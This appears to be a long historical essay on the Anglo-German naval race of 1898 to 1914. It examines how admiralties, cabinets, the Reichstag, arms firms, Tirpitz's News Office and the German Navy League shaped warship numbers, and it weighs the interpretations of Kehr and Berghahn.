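# Navy leagues, shipbuilding firms and the domestic politics of naval races

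## Who decided how many warships were built before 1914?

Between 1898 and 1914 Britain and Germany competed to build the largest warships of their day. Britain had the world's strongest navy and intended to keep its lead. Germany, a land power with a modest coastal fleet, set out to build a battle fleet strong enough to make Britain treat it as an equal. Governments placed the orders, but they faced vocal public pressure. Navy leagues, voluntary associations that campaigned for a larger navy, recruited members in both countries. Newspapers demanded more ships, and the firms that made guns, armour and hulls depended partly on the contracts for their income.

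Historians disagree about how much groups outside the ruling elites influenced warship building. In *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), published in 1914-1918-online, Dirk Bönker puts the thinking of the ruling elites first, but argues that naval industries and their allies in politics and the press helped to make the British and German programmes non-negotiable. Michael Epkenhans, in *Krupp and the Imperial German Navy, 1898-1914* (2000), gives politicians and military officials the defining role. Judging between these accounts requires knowing what the two countries were counting and who could change the number.

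### What the two navies counted

Countries measured the naval race in capital ships, the largest and most expensive warships, which were either battleships or battle cruisers. Battleships had the heaviest guns and the thickest armour, while battle cruisers had guns of similar size but gave up some armour for speed.

Britain judged its naval strength by the two-power standard, the rule that the Royal Navy should be stronger than the next two strongest navies combined. Parliament adopted this rule in 1889 with France and Russia in mind. The historian Matthew Seligmann writes in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that the public saw this simple formula as the basis of national security. Such a formula suits campaigners because anyone with a list of ships can check it.

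HMS Dreadnought, which the Royal Navy completed in 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships had carried four heavy guns and a mixture of lighter ones. Her name became the word for every all-big-gun capital ship. Sandhaus writes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new design made all earlier ones obsolete and so wiped out Britain's existing lead.

The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy and ordered its ships, put it less strongly. Reginald McKenna, the minister at its head, told the Commons in March 1909 that the older ships could still fight but that their useful lives were now shorter. In his speech, recorded in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1909), the official record of debates, he compared the problem to a manufacturer's decision about when to scrap old machinery. He added that Britain could man and maintain about fifty battleships, so twelve new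 ships would replace twelve old ones, and in time only dreadnoughts would matter. Britain's lead in dreadnoughts was narrow. A year earlier, Britain had ten built or under construction, against Germany's five.

Germany could not exploit the opening just by laying down hulls. Seligmann explains that a dreadnought's turrets, with their heavy guns and the complicated mountings that turned and raised them, took longer to make than the ship itself. McKenna told the Commons that the country could produce less in guns, mountings and armour than in hulls and machinery, and he thought the reason obvious. Shipyards and engine works can build for merchants in peacetime, but only navies buy 12-inch gun mountings, so the capacity to make them exists only where a government has paid for it or seems likely to.

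Few firms could make heavy gun mountings or armour plate. According to Hansard (1909), the Admiralty had until then bought its 12-inch mountings from two firms, the Elswick Ordnance Works and Vickers, and was about to give a third, the Coventry Ordnance Works, a trial order. In Germany, the Krupp-Dillinger combine made almost all the navy's armour plate, and Seligmann finds that the naval authorities could not make it deliver on time. Late armour, along with hasty design changes and slow inspections, helps to explain why German yards in 1909 needed 36 to 40 months for a large ship when the British reckoned on two years.

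The bottleneck also meant that the real decision to build a ship came earlier. Hansard (1909) shows that by October 1909 the Admiralty had provisionally ordered the gun mountings for a ship whose keel it expected to lay the following April. Anyone who watched only the shipyards would have learned of a programme about six months late.

### How Britain decided

Each winter the British Admiralty worked out what it wanted, the Cabinet argued about it, and in March the government asked Parliament for the money in the naval estimates.

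The Admiralty's request came from a board made up of a civilian minister, the First Lord, and senior officers, the Sea Lords. They based the number of ships on what foreign navies were doing. McKenna told the Commons that no one could fix limits to the navy in advance, because they depended on the progress of foreign powers. Information about foreign yards therefore mattered a great deal, but by Seligmann's account the Admiralty had only £500 a year for spying before Britain founded a secret service at the end of 1909. The Admiralty relied on German newspapers and Reichstag debates, the naval attaché in Berlin, and businessmen. Trevor Dawson of Vickers reported regularly on German yards and on purchases of nickel, a metal used in armour and guns. A firm could therefore influence the Admiralty's request from the start by shaping what the navy believed about its rival. The Admiralty was aware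 of this danger, and when the manager of the Coventry works sent a warning about Krupp in 1906, the officer who handled it asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source".

The hard bargaining took place in Cabinet. The Liberals, in office from the end of 1905, had promised to spend less on arms, and a group of ministers known as the economists pressed them to keep that promise. In December 1907 the Cabinet tried to trim the coming estimates, and the junior Sea Lords responded with a memorandum on the consequences. In January 1909 the Sea Lords let it be known that they would resign together if ministers ignored their warnings. Such a threat works mainly because the public would hear of the resignations. Newspapers and leagues were most useful to the Admiralty here, because they could make it more politically damaging for ministers to refuse its demands.

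Parliament's approval was the last step. The First Lord presented the total, and the Commons voted the money under separate heads. The total was £35.1 million for 1909–10 and, as Hansard (1910) records, £40.6 million for the following year. MPs could question ministers, and the opposition could move a censure. Arthur Lee did so on the ground that the government's policy on new battleships did "not sufficiently secure the safety of the Empire" (Hansard). Some Liberals resented the way their opponents used military and naval experts. In another debate in Hansard, one complained of "expert intimidation of this House" and warned that surrendering the estimates to these experts would end economy and social reform.

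A Cabinet with a secure majority could get its way. In July 1906 the government cut its estimates from four dreadnoughts to three, although the Commons had already approved four in the early stages. Arthur Balfour, the opposition leader, recalled three years later that his side had protested and the majority had ignored them.

Firms had another opportunity between the Admiralty's planning and Parliament's vote. McKenna insisted, in Hansard, that the Admiralty could not give orders in November that Parliament would sanction only in March. But it could tell its two suppliers of mountings that orders were probable, and it did so in November 1908. Both firms began enlarging their plant in February 1909. There was nothing sinister in this, given how long mountings took to make, but it meant that two private companies had staked money on a larger programme before the Commons had seen it.

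### How Germany decided

Germany's Naval Laws set how many ships of each class the navy should have and at what age it should replace them. The Imperial Naval Office, the ministry that planned, bought and publicised the fleet, drafted these laws under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, its head from 1897. Kaiser Wilhelm II, who appointed Tirpitz and loved ships, gave him backing that no British First Lord had. Tirpitz did not answer to a parliamentary majority, and according to Bönker, he could veto any naval agreement with Britain, even when successive chancellors wanted an agreement.

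A draft law still needed the consent of the Bundesrat, which represented the governments of the German states, and the elected Reichstag. The official index to the Reichstag's debates records the first law's passage under *Marine*. Deputies gave it a first reading over three sittings in December 1897 and sent it to their budget commission. They took it up again in late March 1898, approved the size of the fleet by 212 votes to 139 and the rules for replacing ships by 193 to 118, and finished with a third reading. The law is dated 10 April.

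Judging by the index, Reichstag deputies worried most about their own power. For the first reading, it lists fifteen page references under budget rights and their binding, more than for any other subject. The worry was reasonable. The Reichstag kept its yearly vote on the money, and the draft of the second law, published with its official justification in the Karlsruher Zeitung's *Die Flottengesetz-Novelle* (1900), repeated that promise in its third paragraph. But a deputy who refused the money would now be refusing ships that the law already prescribed. The next German ships were due unless a majority voted to stop them, whereas Britain had no commitment to a new battleship until the Cabinet asked for it that year.

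In the same draft, the Imperial Naval Office counted 46 large ships to build over sixteen years. It spread them evenly, which gave a regular building tempo (the number of capital ships begun each year) of three. It estimated that the ships and their armament would cost 1,600 million marks, of which 603 million would come from loans. The office also wanted to remove the ceiling on spending in the 1898 law. It argued that higher prices for other ships and larger stocks of ammunition would use up nearly all of the 35 million marks meant for large ships in the next three years.

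Outside groups had to time their pressure on this system, and the best time was before and during the passage of a law. In 1900 nearly four months separated the first reading in February from the second in June, long enough to lobby the parties whose votes the government needed, above all the Catholic Centre Party. The Reichstag also received petitions, but simply declared them disposed of. Parties could also demand concessions for their votes. The Reichstag's *Marine* entry for that session shows that, alongside the 1900 law, the house adopted a resolution asking the chancellor to open the frontiers to foreign farm workers, an issue unrelated to ships but important to landowners. Deputies argued about the manufacturers' profits on armour plate before passing the law by 201 votes to 103.

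Much of the pressure came from the ministry itself. The Imperial Naval Office had its own press bureau, which deputies were already discussing in December 1897. While preparing the second navy law, the office also kept a file of press comment, which survives in the Bundesarchiv's *Vorarbeiten für die Novelle zum Flottengesetz*. Once a law had passed, a league that wanted more ships had to persuade the government to introduce an amendment. Shipbuilding firms had less need to do this, because they knew from the law roughly how much work was coming and could concentrate on prices and their share of the orders.

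### The race in outline

- 1898: The Reichstag passes the first Naval Law, for a fleet of 19 battleships.
- 1900: The second law raises the target to 38 battleships and 14 large cruisers. Germany plans to begin two battleships a year, as Hansard (1904) notes, and generally one large cruiser.
- 1904–07: Britain settles its disputes with France and then Russia, and Japan destroys most of the Russian fleet. Germany begins to replace them as the navy against which Britain builds.
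- 1906: HMS Dreadnought enters service. Germany adopts the new type and adds six large cruisers to its legal total. Britain cuts its programme for the year from four dreadnoughts to three.
- 1908: A further amendment makes Germany replace its battleships sooner, which lifts the building tempo from three ships a year to four until 1911, as McKenna later explained in Hansard (1911). Britain orders two.
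- 1909: Amid fears of German acceleration, meaning the ordering or starting of ships before their scheduled date, Britain provides for eight.
- 1912: The British war minister, Richard Haldane, visits Berlin and fails to get an agreement. The last amendment adds three battleships. Winston Churchill, by now First Lord, proposes a naval holiday, in which both countries would start no capital ships for a year, and he returns to the idea in 1913.
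- 1914: Britain goes to war with 45 dreadnoughts built or building, and Germany with 26.

Bönker concludes that Britain had won the open naval race almost as soon as it began, that clear-headed people in both countries saw this at the time, and that German navy leaders struggled until 1914 to admit it. If he is right, the later German ships are hard to explain by strategy alone, and domestic politics is a natural place to look for other reasons.

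### What would count as influence

The size of a navy league, the intensity of a newspaper campaign and the profits of a gunmaker show that people wanted more ships, but not that their efforts led to more being built. A league that demanded ships the admirals had already decided to request may have changed nothing, and a firm could profit from building a ship the navy would have bought anyway.

Much stronger evidence would be a ship that the government ordered although its naval planners had not asked for it, or a cut that ministers or a parliamentary majority wanted but dropped because of outside pressure. Identifying either case requires knowing what the planners and politicians wanted before the campaign began.

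The German naval draft of January 1900 asked for thirteen extra cruisers for overseas service and reserve, six large and seven small. In May a telegram from Berlin in the New Zealand Herald's *The German Navy* (1900) reported that a compromise between the "Agrarian and Clerical parties" had struck thirteen cruisers from the programme. Here domestic politics made the fleet smaller. In 1906 the Reichstag voted six large cruisers, giving the Imperial Naval Office the large ships it had wanted since 1900. Agitation in the years between may have helped reverse the earlier cut, but the 1906 law does not show this without evidence that the parties moved because of the campaigners.

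British numbers are harder to explain, because the answer depends on which Admiralty request one starts from. In 1905 the Admiralty said it needed four large armoured ships a year. McKenna told the Commons that by July 1909 Britain had provided for twelve since that statement, against Germany's fourteen (Hansard 1909). The four further ships that the government confirmed that summer bring the British total to sixteen in four yearly programmes, which matches the 1905 rate. Measured against the 1905 request, the eight ships of 1909 made up a shortfall. But the Admiralty had opened that winter's argument by asking for six, and two of the eight need another explanation if one starts from that request.

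Planners and campaigners also talked to each other, which weakens any test that treats them as separate. Tirpitz's office ran a press bureau, and the Admiralty received reports from a director of Vickers. Public demand that a ministry helped to stir up may still matter, because it can persuade a reluctant Cabinet or Reichstag. In that case, though, the ministry proposed the number of ships, and public pressure secured the votes to pay for them.

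## Was the German fleet programme designed to serve domestic politics?

If Tirpitz's ministry chose the number of ships and public pressure mainly helped it win votes, the reasons for the programme were those of Tirpitz and the government he served. In public they said that Germany needed a battle fleet to protect its trade and colonies. In 1930 the German historian Eckart Kehr argued in *Schlachtflottenbau und Parteipolitik* ("Battleship Building and Party Politics") that the real reasons were domestic. Most German historians of his day gave foreign policy priority over domestic politics, and they largely rejected the book. From the 1960s a younger generation of historians revived his argument.

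### A bargain over steel and grain

Kehr argued that the fleet rested on a bargain between heavy industry and the great landowners. Heavy industry wanted battleships because they meant large orders for steel, armour and guns. The landowners cared little about battleships but wanted higher import duties to keep out cheap foreign grain. Their deputies therefore voted for ships, and the industrialists accepted higher bread prices for their workers. Both groups also feared the Social Democrats, the workers' party. In Kehr's view, the bargain held the propertied classes together against that party, and a great national navy might win some workers back to the Kaiser's state. Historians use the term "social imperialism" for this use of expansion abroad to protect the social order at home.

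Gary Weir, in *The Origins of German Seapower* (1982), summarises Kehr as concluding that financial and political interests inside Germany, not foreign pressure, produced the fleet. Kehr sometimes went further, writing in a passage quoted in Tyler Self's *Primacy of Maritime Strategy in Naval Shipbuilding* that the people in charge thought they were acting independently but "merely executed what was predetermined by social power relations". Nobody can test that claim against Tirpitz's papers, because anything he wrote about Britain could be dismissed as another illusion. The bargain is easier to check, because it required willing partners, enough votes and a benefit for each side.

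### Berghahn's crisis strategy

Volker Berghahn's *Der Tirpitz-Plan* (1971) again treated Tirpitz as the man directing the fleet programme, and its subtitle describes the plan as a strategy for a domestic crisis. In his account, the crisis arose because industrial growth was creating a large working class. All adult men could vote in Reichstag elections, and the monarchy and the landed elite feared a chamber filled with Social Democrats. The Reichstag could not dismiss ministers, but its annual budget vote gave it leverage over them. Tirpitz wanted the Naval Laws to leave little for a later, more hostile majority to decide. A strong navy would then win Germany power and prosperity overseas, and the government would take the credit at home.

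Weir reads Berghahn as showing that Tirpitz meant to challenge Britain for mastery of the seas, so Britain was more than a pretext in this version. The domestic plan depended on that challenge, because a fleet that Britain could ignore would have brought the Kaiser little prestige.

Kehr's argument depends on a deal between interest groups, while Berghahn's requires only that the ministry intended the fleet programme to serve domestic politics and that the fleet law actually weakened the Reichstag.

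### Who wanted the laws, and who voted for them

Kehr was right that industry wanted naval work. In 1891 the directors of Vulcan, a large shipyard at Stettin, wrote to Tirpitz's predecessor asking for a clearer idea of the navy's plans, because they wanted the work and did not know how to prepare for it. Weir also describes a meeting at the Kaiserhof in Berlin on 13 January 1898. The Central Association of German Industrialists and Adolf Woermann, Hamburg's leading supporter of the fleet, brought together 251 individuals and groups, among them 78 presidents of chambers of commerce. The participants agreed to work together to get the first Naval Law through the Reichstag.

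But they were campaigning for numbers that the navy had already fixed. In a memorandum of June 1897, seven months before the meeting, Tirpitz had set out a fleet of 19 battleships and their supporting ships, for 408 million marks between 1898 and 1905. The core of this plan dated from 1895, when the navy's High Command, which then handled operations, had asked for two squadrons of eight battleships by 1908, with the cost spread evenly over the years. Those 16 ships, a flagship and two ships in reserve make 19. Industry's support may have helped the law to pass, but the number of battleships came from naval officers' ideas about how a battle fleet should fight.

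The landowners' side of the bargain is harder to establish. Self describes the majority of 1900 as a coalition of middle-class industrialists and conservative landowners, in which the landowners received duties on imported grain. The duties also helped to offset the deficits that shipbuilding made worse. But the Reichstag did not pass the new tariff, with its higher grain duties, until December 1902, two and a half years after the second Naval Law. If landowners voted for ships in return for these duties, they were relying on a promise. Governments do make such promises, and deputies who wanted a tariff had good reason to stay on good terms with ministers, but the naval votes alone are not enough to establish whether a promise influenced any deputies.

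The subjects debated in the Reichstag offer a little evidence. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Registereintrag der stenographischen Reichstagsberichte*, the index to the 1898 debates, lists eight page references to agriculture over the three readings, far fewer than to the Reichstag's budget rights. On 12 June 1900 the house approved the larger fleet by 199 votes to 107, and the library's index entries for that day include six references to foreign farm workers but only one to agriculture and the naval bill. Page counts are a crude measure, and politicians seldom announce a bargain in debate. Still, the landowners were plainly asking for concessions in 1900, including cheap labour, and they had helped the Centre Party to strike the thirteen cruisers from the bill. It looks as if they were bargaining hard over a bill they did not much care about either way.

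The Centre, whose votes Tirpitz needed, is the bigger difficulty for Kehr's argument. It was neither the party of the steelmakers nor that of the great Prussian landowners. In 1897 its deputies forced the budget commission to cut the naval estimates by 19 per cent, although the request included only one battleship. A year later its leader, Ernst Lieber, backed a law for a whole fleet. Weir attributes the change to Lieber's hope that the naval question would make the Centre Germany's national party and the arbiter of disputes in the Reichstag, and that his help would win more freedom for the Catholic Church.

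Lieber also wanted firm limits on spending, and Tirpitz seems to have been less successful at sidestepping them than Weir suggests. The 1898 law contained a ceiling, which the Imperial Naval Office was anxious to remove by January 1900. The law also barred the government from covering a shortfall with taxes on mass consumption, and the 1900 bill kept this ban. The Centre therefore set its own conditions for supporting the fleet, and some of them constrained the government.

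A defender of Kehr can reply that many of the Centre's voters were farmers, who also stood to gain from grain duties. The bargain then still holds, but it includes nearly every party outside the left, so it no longer explains much about why those parties settled on battleships.

### Tirpitz's remedy for Social Democracy

Before he took office, Tirpitz wrote in a private letter that the national task of imperialism and the profit from it offered "a powerful palliative against both educated and uneducated social democrats". Self notes that the social explanation of the fleet relies on letters like this one. Since Tirpitz was not addressing voters or deputies, the remark is good evidence of what he believed, but it is weaker evidence of why he wanted the ships.

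The High Command's programme of 1895 dealt only with a war against France and Russia. When the Kaiser's naval staff asked Tirpitz to comment, he accepted the proposed ships with small changes. He added that public support had to be roused so that the Reichstag would commit itself for many years, and he cited the benefits at home as part of this argument. He also argued that the fleet should guard against interference by Britain as well as fight France and Russia. He made both arguments after the High Command had worked out the first set of ship numbers. In 1894 he had already argued that a state with world trade, industry and colonies needed a fleet able to take the offensive, which suggests that he would have wanted battleships even if Germany had had no socialists.

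The fleet was supposed to weaken the Social Democrats, but it failed. Their leader, August Bebel, told the Reichstag in March 1898 that Britain would crush Germany even if the navy completed every ship in the law, and other deputies responded with prolonged laughter. His party went on opposing the programme, and in 1912 it won more seats than any other. Until then, Tirpitz's officers had left its deputies out of the tours of ships and dockyards that they arranged for other members. The officers were courting the parties whose votes they needed and made little effort with the Social Democrats.

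The idea may have had more appeal among the educated. Grimmer-Solem, in *Imperialist Socialism of the Chair*, treats the economist Gustav Schmoller as an ideal test of social imperialism, because he campaigned for the fleet and was also a leading social reformer. For someone like him, containing socialism could mean improving workers' lives as well as defending the landowners' position. Such a supporter does not fit easily into Kehr's account of frightened elites, though Kehr knew of Schmoller's importance.

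### How the Naval Laws bound later parliaments

The replacement clause is the best evidence for Berghahn's argument. The index to the 1898 debates calls it an *Aeternat*, meaning a provision with no end date. A later Reichstag could refuse a year's funding, but repealing the clause also required the Bundesrat's consent. The state governments could therefore keep a Naval Law in force against any majority of deputies.

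The average number of ships ordered each year equals the number of ships in the fleet divided by the life of a ship. A fleet of 60 capital ships that each last 20 years needs three new ships a year indefinitely, and the navy does not have to make a new case for any of them. The table applies the same calculation to each law.

| Law | Battleships | Replaced after | Large cruisers | Replaced after | Average yearly order once the fleet is complete |
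|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 19, plus 8 coastal ironclads | 25 years | 12 | 20 years | 27/25 + 12/20 = 1.68 |
| 1900 | 38 | 25 years | 14 | 20 years | 38/25 + 14/20 = 2.22 |
| 1906 | 38 | 25 years | 20 | 20 years | 38/25 + 20/20 = 2.52 |
| 1908 | 38 | 20 years | 20 | 20 years | 58/20 = 2.90 |
| 1912 | 41 | 20 years | 20 | 20 years | 61/20 = 3.05 |

The early navy laws fell well short of securing an automatic building rate of three large ships a year. Germany could plan on that rate after 1900 only because the fleet was still growing. Of the 46 large ships in the 1900 draft, as the Karlsruher Zeitung printed it, 27 were replacements and 19 were additions. Once the additions were complete, the rate would have dropped to about two and a half ships a year under the draft, and to little more than two under the law the Reichstag passed, which left out the six extra large cruisers.

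The 1908 amendment closed most of the gap. Jonathan Steinberg's *The Novelle of 1908* (1971) prints the full text. The amendment gave battleships the 20-year life that large cruisers already had, counted from the first instalment of money for the old ship to the first instalment for its replacement. As McKenna told the Commons (Hansard), it left the nominal size of the fleet unchanged, but it raised the long-run order for battleships from 1.52 a year to 1.90, an increase of a quarter.

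Cutting the ships' service life from 25 to 20 years had a larger immediate effect. Under the 1900 schedule, seven coastal ironclads and the four battleships of the Brandenburg class were due for replacement between 1914 and 1917. The cut moved those dates to 1909–1912, which is much of the reason the building rate could rise to four ships a year. The 1900 draft also counted the small coastal ironclads as battleships until they were replaced, so in the dreadnought era the navy could replace a weak ship with one of the most powerful afloat.

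Ordering ships early left fewer to order later, and observers were soon asking what would happen after that dip. According to Hansard (1911), the British MP Leo Chiozza Money asked in April 1911 whether the law would automatically require three first-class battleships a year after 1917, as the German writer Count Reventlow had explained. The answer depended on when the Reichstag had first funded each existing ship, since one first funded in 1898 was due for replacement in 1918.

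It is less clear whether Tirpitz had planned all this from the start. Berghahn argues that Tirpitz moved in stages and hid the fleet's final size from deputies who would have refused to approve it all at once. The sequence of laws fits that account, but it would also fit if Tirpitz had no such plan and got what he could whenever a crisis abroad made the Reichstag more willing to pay.

The deputies were not simply Tirpitz's dupes, either. *Die Ära Tirpitz 1897–1914*, a German study of how the navy won trust for its plans, criticises Berghahn for treating the Reichstag as civilians in credulous awe of military experts. It describes the laws as a moral commitment on both sides: the deputies would keep paying for what they had approved, and Tirpitz would not surprise them with new demands as his predecessor had. Many of them had tired of the old quarrels over naval spending, which Francke still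 recalled in *Zehn Jahre deutscher Flottenentwicklung*, ten years after the first law. The sociologist Max Weber remarked in January 1898 that the bill embarrassed its opponents because its demands were so modest.

Tirpitz broke his side of this understanding within two years. The first law was meant to run until 1903, but in January 1900 the Imperial Naval Office announced that the fleet had to be enlarged sooner. Deputies who felt trapped could have objected then, but the share voting for the fleet's new size rose from 60 per cent in 1898 to 65 per cent. They also knew what they were approving in 1908, when, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek index for that year, they discussed faster replacement and shorter ship life in at least seven sittings.

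The Reichstag's yearly budget vote also kept some force. The Naval Laws prescribed battleships without fixing their price, and deputies came to complain regularly about the rising cost of capital ships. Self reports that by 1908 Tirpitz was placing some contracts before the Reichstag had approved them. He was certainly willing to bypass the deputies, but he would not have needed to if the Naval Laws had already removed their control.

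### Strategy, the Kaiser and the navy's own ambitions

Historians who put strategy first can start from the official justification for the 1900 law. According to this justification, in a war with a much stronger naval power, the existing German fleet would sooner or later be defeated or shut in port. The enemy could then stop Germany's sea trade by blockading only a few large harbours, and a year of this would destroy that trade. On this reasoning, Germany needed a fleet so strong that even a victorious enemy would be left too weak to protect its own position in the world. The fleet did not have to match the strongest navy, which could not usually concentrate all its ships in one place.

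This was the risk theory, but Tirpitz sometimes hoped for more. Self writes that Tirpitz, at his most optimistic, calculated that two German battleships for every three British ones would let Germany dominate the North Sea. Epkenhans's *Schlachtflottenbau und Werftindustrie (1897-1914)* likewise gives the goal as equality with Britain. Walther Hubatsch, whom Weir treats as the champion of the older naval history, accepted Tirpitz's claim that the fleet was defensive.

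Building three ships a year fits this strategy as well as it fits Berghahn's domestic plan, so the replacement arithmetic is not evidence for one explanation over the other. If ships on both sides last 20 years, that rate gives Germany a fleet of 60. To keep a lead of more than three to two, Britain would need over 90 capital ships and would have to begin more than four and a half a year. A steady German programme would therefore put pressure on the British Treasury as well as on the Reichstag.

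The choice of battleships over cruisers is better evidence of the programme's purpose. Cruisers could have kept the shipyards in business, and a government seeking prestige could have sent them round the world to show the flag. The former chancellor Otto von Bismarck told Tirpitz in 1897 that he would have liked more cruisers, though he would have voted for the bill as it stood. Tirpitz wanted battleships because he expected to fight a fleet action in the North Sea. Kehr's followers can answer that battleships suited Krupp because they used the most armour and heavy guns. But the navy had called for squadrons of battleships in its doctrine since 1894, for tactical reasons.

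Other countries were also expanding their fleets. Gerhard Mollin calculates in *"Schlachtflottenbau" vor 1914* that the total tonnage of eight powers' heavy ships rose from 1.1 million in 1889 to 5.8 million in 1914. A bargain between German landowners and steelmakers cannot have caused an increase that size across eight countries. At most, it explains why Germany joined in when it did and wrote its programme into law.

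The evidence that Wilhelm II drove the programme is weaker than his reputation suggests. He wanted a great navy, but his meddling had helped to defeat earlier bills. In August 1897 his friend Philipp zu Eulenburg warned him that people saw the coming bill as his own "sport" and advised him to leave the talking to experts. Wilhelm promised to keep his beak shut and use it only for eating, drinking and smoking. The law that followed provided for fewer ships than he wanted, and his idea for a hybrid of cruiser and battleship was not adopted.

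The ambitions of Tirpitz and his office explain more. He pushed the High Command aside, and it was later broken up. In 1899 he used his access to the Kaiser to stop publication of a book by Vice Admiral Curt von Maltzahn, who thought the battle fleet should not take all the navy's resources. Weir asks whether Tirpitz had by then tied his career and public image so closely to the battleship that he could not change his mind. If so, an organisation's defence of the plan on which it had grown was a domestic cause of the programme, though neither Kehr nor Berghahn made it central.

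All of these historians give domestic politics some role. Even the strategic justification of 1900 included a warning that losing sea trade would bring economic ruin and, soon after, social disaster. Weir, who thinks the navy usually got its way with industry, still regards Tirpitz's political talent as essential to every Naval Law from 1898 to 1912. Self doubts that strategy always comes first in shipbuilding. He does not settle how far social motives drove Germany's leaders, but he accepts that these motives help explain how Tirpitz won his majorities.

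## Who created the German Navy League, and who controlled it?

In a memorandum of January 1896, Tirpitz was already counting on public pressure to move the Reichstag. *Krupp und die Öffentlichkeit im 19. Jahrhundert* (Wolbring 2000), a study of how the Krupp steel and arms firm dealt with the public, quotes the memorandum. In June 1897 he set up his ministry's press bureau, the News Office, to organise public pressure. The German Navy League (Deutscher Flottenverein) followed in April 1898. Ten years later the League had about a million members and was complaining in its magazine that Tirpitz's latest bill was too small.

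### The News Office

August von Heeringen, a naval officer, ran the News Office. *Die Ära Tirpitz 1897–1914* quotes an August 1897 letter in which the Kaiser told his friend Eulenburg that the new office was supplying 1,000 to 1,500 newspapers with naval material, some of them through middlemen.

Heeringen described his methods in a memorandum of September 1900, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The German Naval Office and Public Opinion* (1900). He gave short items that he wanted to look official to Wolff's telegraph agency. He sent longer pieces that were not supposed to look official through the commercial services that supplied newspapers with ready-made copy. He wanted articles of about a column and a half, written in a captivating style. The larger Berlin papers had their own naval writers and sometimes refused what he offered, so he proposed to cultivate the provincial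 press, whose readers he thought more receptive. He had free photographs for illustrated magazines. He also recommended slide lectures, wall maps for schools and children's books, and wished somebody would write a sensational novel or play about the navy.

The office also recruited university professors. According to the memorandum's editors, the office paid them to speak for the fleet, but Heeringen put more weight on personal acquaintance, a steady supply of printed matter and recognition from the Kaiser. He noted that the pamphlets would influence recipients in the right direction "without always being aware of it". Some professors needed little persuading, and in November 1899 a Berlin group around the historian Hans Delbrück and the economist Gustav Schmoller set up its own naval lecture association.

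Heeringen's campaigns followed the parliamentary calendar. He distinguished two periods of agitation, from summer 1897 to spring 1898 and from autumn 1899 to spring 1900, which coincide with the two Naval Laws. Between them the office did calmer educational work, including a naval yearbook called *Nauticus*. He believed he had won over the educated public, but admitted that the masses "have not yet been seized" by the idea of the navy and that hostility among farmers had grown. Because he was reporting on his own performance, these admissions are more trustworthy than his claim of success.

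The News Office also worked to keep dissenting officers quiet, and officers had to clear anything they wrote about the navy with it. From 1905 a corvette captain, Lothar Persius, argued in anonymous articles that Tirpitz's battleships had led to an arms race with Britain, and that submarines could protect the German coast without threatening anyone. According to *Die Ära Tirpitz*, his authorship came out in 1908 and the News Office pursued him for it. A navy doctor then declared him unfit for service, a diagnosis Persius thought was invented. He kept writing for newspapers under his naval rank. Karl Galster, a retired vice admiral, made a similar case in pamphlets from 1907, and some left-liberal deputies took notice. He stopped after the Naval Office set about isolating him, probably because two of his sons were serving in the navy. Experts who wanted fewer battleships therefore had trouble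 reaching the public, whereas the League, when it came to demand more, could do so in a magazine that printed about 375,000 copies.

### Whose idea was the League?

*Deutsche, werdet Mitglieder des Vaterlandes!* (Diziol 2015), the first comprehensive history of the League, attributes its founding to middlemen of Krupp and the Imperial Naval Office. Geoff Eley, author of *Reshaping the Right* (1978), sees the founding as a move by the political and business establishment to preempt a popular association that would have been hard to steer. Wolbring's use of both Krupp's and the Naval Office's papers makes it possible to put the events in order.

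The idea came from Heeringen, who suggested in January 1896, in the margin of Tirpitz's memorandum, that naval associations be founded all over Germany. The Naval Office would secretly direct them, but they would appear to be the work of heavy industry and the merchants of the northern ports. In the autumn of 1897 Tirpitz approached the Central Association of German Industrialists and wrote to Friedrich Alfred Krupp, the owner of the Krupp firm. Krupp agreed to help but insisted that his name be kept out of it, because he knew how the public would react. He referred Tirpitz to a journalist, Victor Schweinburg.

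Schweinburg organised the League, and Krupp recruited its president, Prince Wilhelm of Wied, who presided over the Prussian upper house. On 30 April 1898, 51 men met in Berlin to found the League. Industrialists dominated the meeting, though the shipowner Adolf Woermann and Heinrich Wiegand of the Norddeutscher Lloyd shipping line also came. Krupp did not attend. Prince Heinrich, the Kaiser's brother, became patron.

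The ministry therefore initiated the league, and Krupp's man carried out the plan. This fits Diziol's description, which says who founded the league but not whose idea it was.

Eley's explanation is also partly right, because the popular rival did exist. In January 1898 a man named Stroschein, who owned a small chemical factory in Berlin, asked the Naval Office to support a naval association backed by pharmacists, doctors, merchants and teachers. Tirpitz thought him a crank. Eley's explanation cannot account for the original idea, however, because Heeringen had made his suggestion two years earlier and Tirpitz had approached Krupp the previous autumn. Stroschein's plan may have hurried the founders, and they gave him a seat on their board because the Naval Office did not want two competing leagues. Stroschein later claimed that the idea had been his. The historian Konrad Schilling believed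 him, but Wolbring points out that Schilling had not used the Naval Office's files.

The League came too late to help with the first Naval Law, which was already almost three weeks old when the founders met.

### The fall of Victor Schweinburg

Schweinburg made his living from political information. About 300 newspapers took his news service in 1897, and he looked after the industrialists' interests at a Berlin daily. Krupp began writing to him regularly in March 1896, at first mainly to find out quickly what ministers were doing. In their letters they used "ship" as a code word for the Kaiser. Krupp paid him 113,000 marks between 1896 and 1898 and also financed a second news service, which Schweinburg edited in Berlin but sent out from Karlsruhe so that south German editors would not know it came from the capital.

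Besides getting ships built, the two men hoped naval propaganda would make the Kaiser more popular and strengthen the alliance of industrialists and landowners that Johannes von Miquel, the Prussian finance minister, was trying to build. Kehr ascribed a similar purpose to the fleet itself. Tirpitz, however, needed support from well outside that alliance.

The difference caused little trouble at first. In the summer of 1898 Delbrück and Schmoller's circle offered to join the League if each of their three political groups got a seat on its executive committee. Schweinburg would accept only Delbrück, so they stayed out, and Tirpitz did not intervene. In October 1899 the Kaiser declared in Hamburg that Germany bitterly needed a strong fleet. The speech opened the campaign for the second Naval Law before Tirpitz was ready, and he now wanted allies in every party.

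On 12 November a Berlin newspaper, the *Tägliche Rundschau*, published a letter from Stroschein, who insisted that the movement had come from the German people and not from big industry. The editor added that Schweinburg was the main obstacle to the League's growth. On 14 November *Germania*, the Centre Party's newspaper, attacked Schweinburg's Jewish descent and remarked that a good part of the public's sacrifices for the fleet would end up in the pockets of great capitalists. News came on 16 November that the professors had founded their own association. Tirpitz could hardly ignore the Centre's newspaper, because he needed the party's votes.

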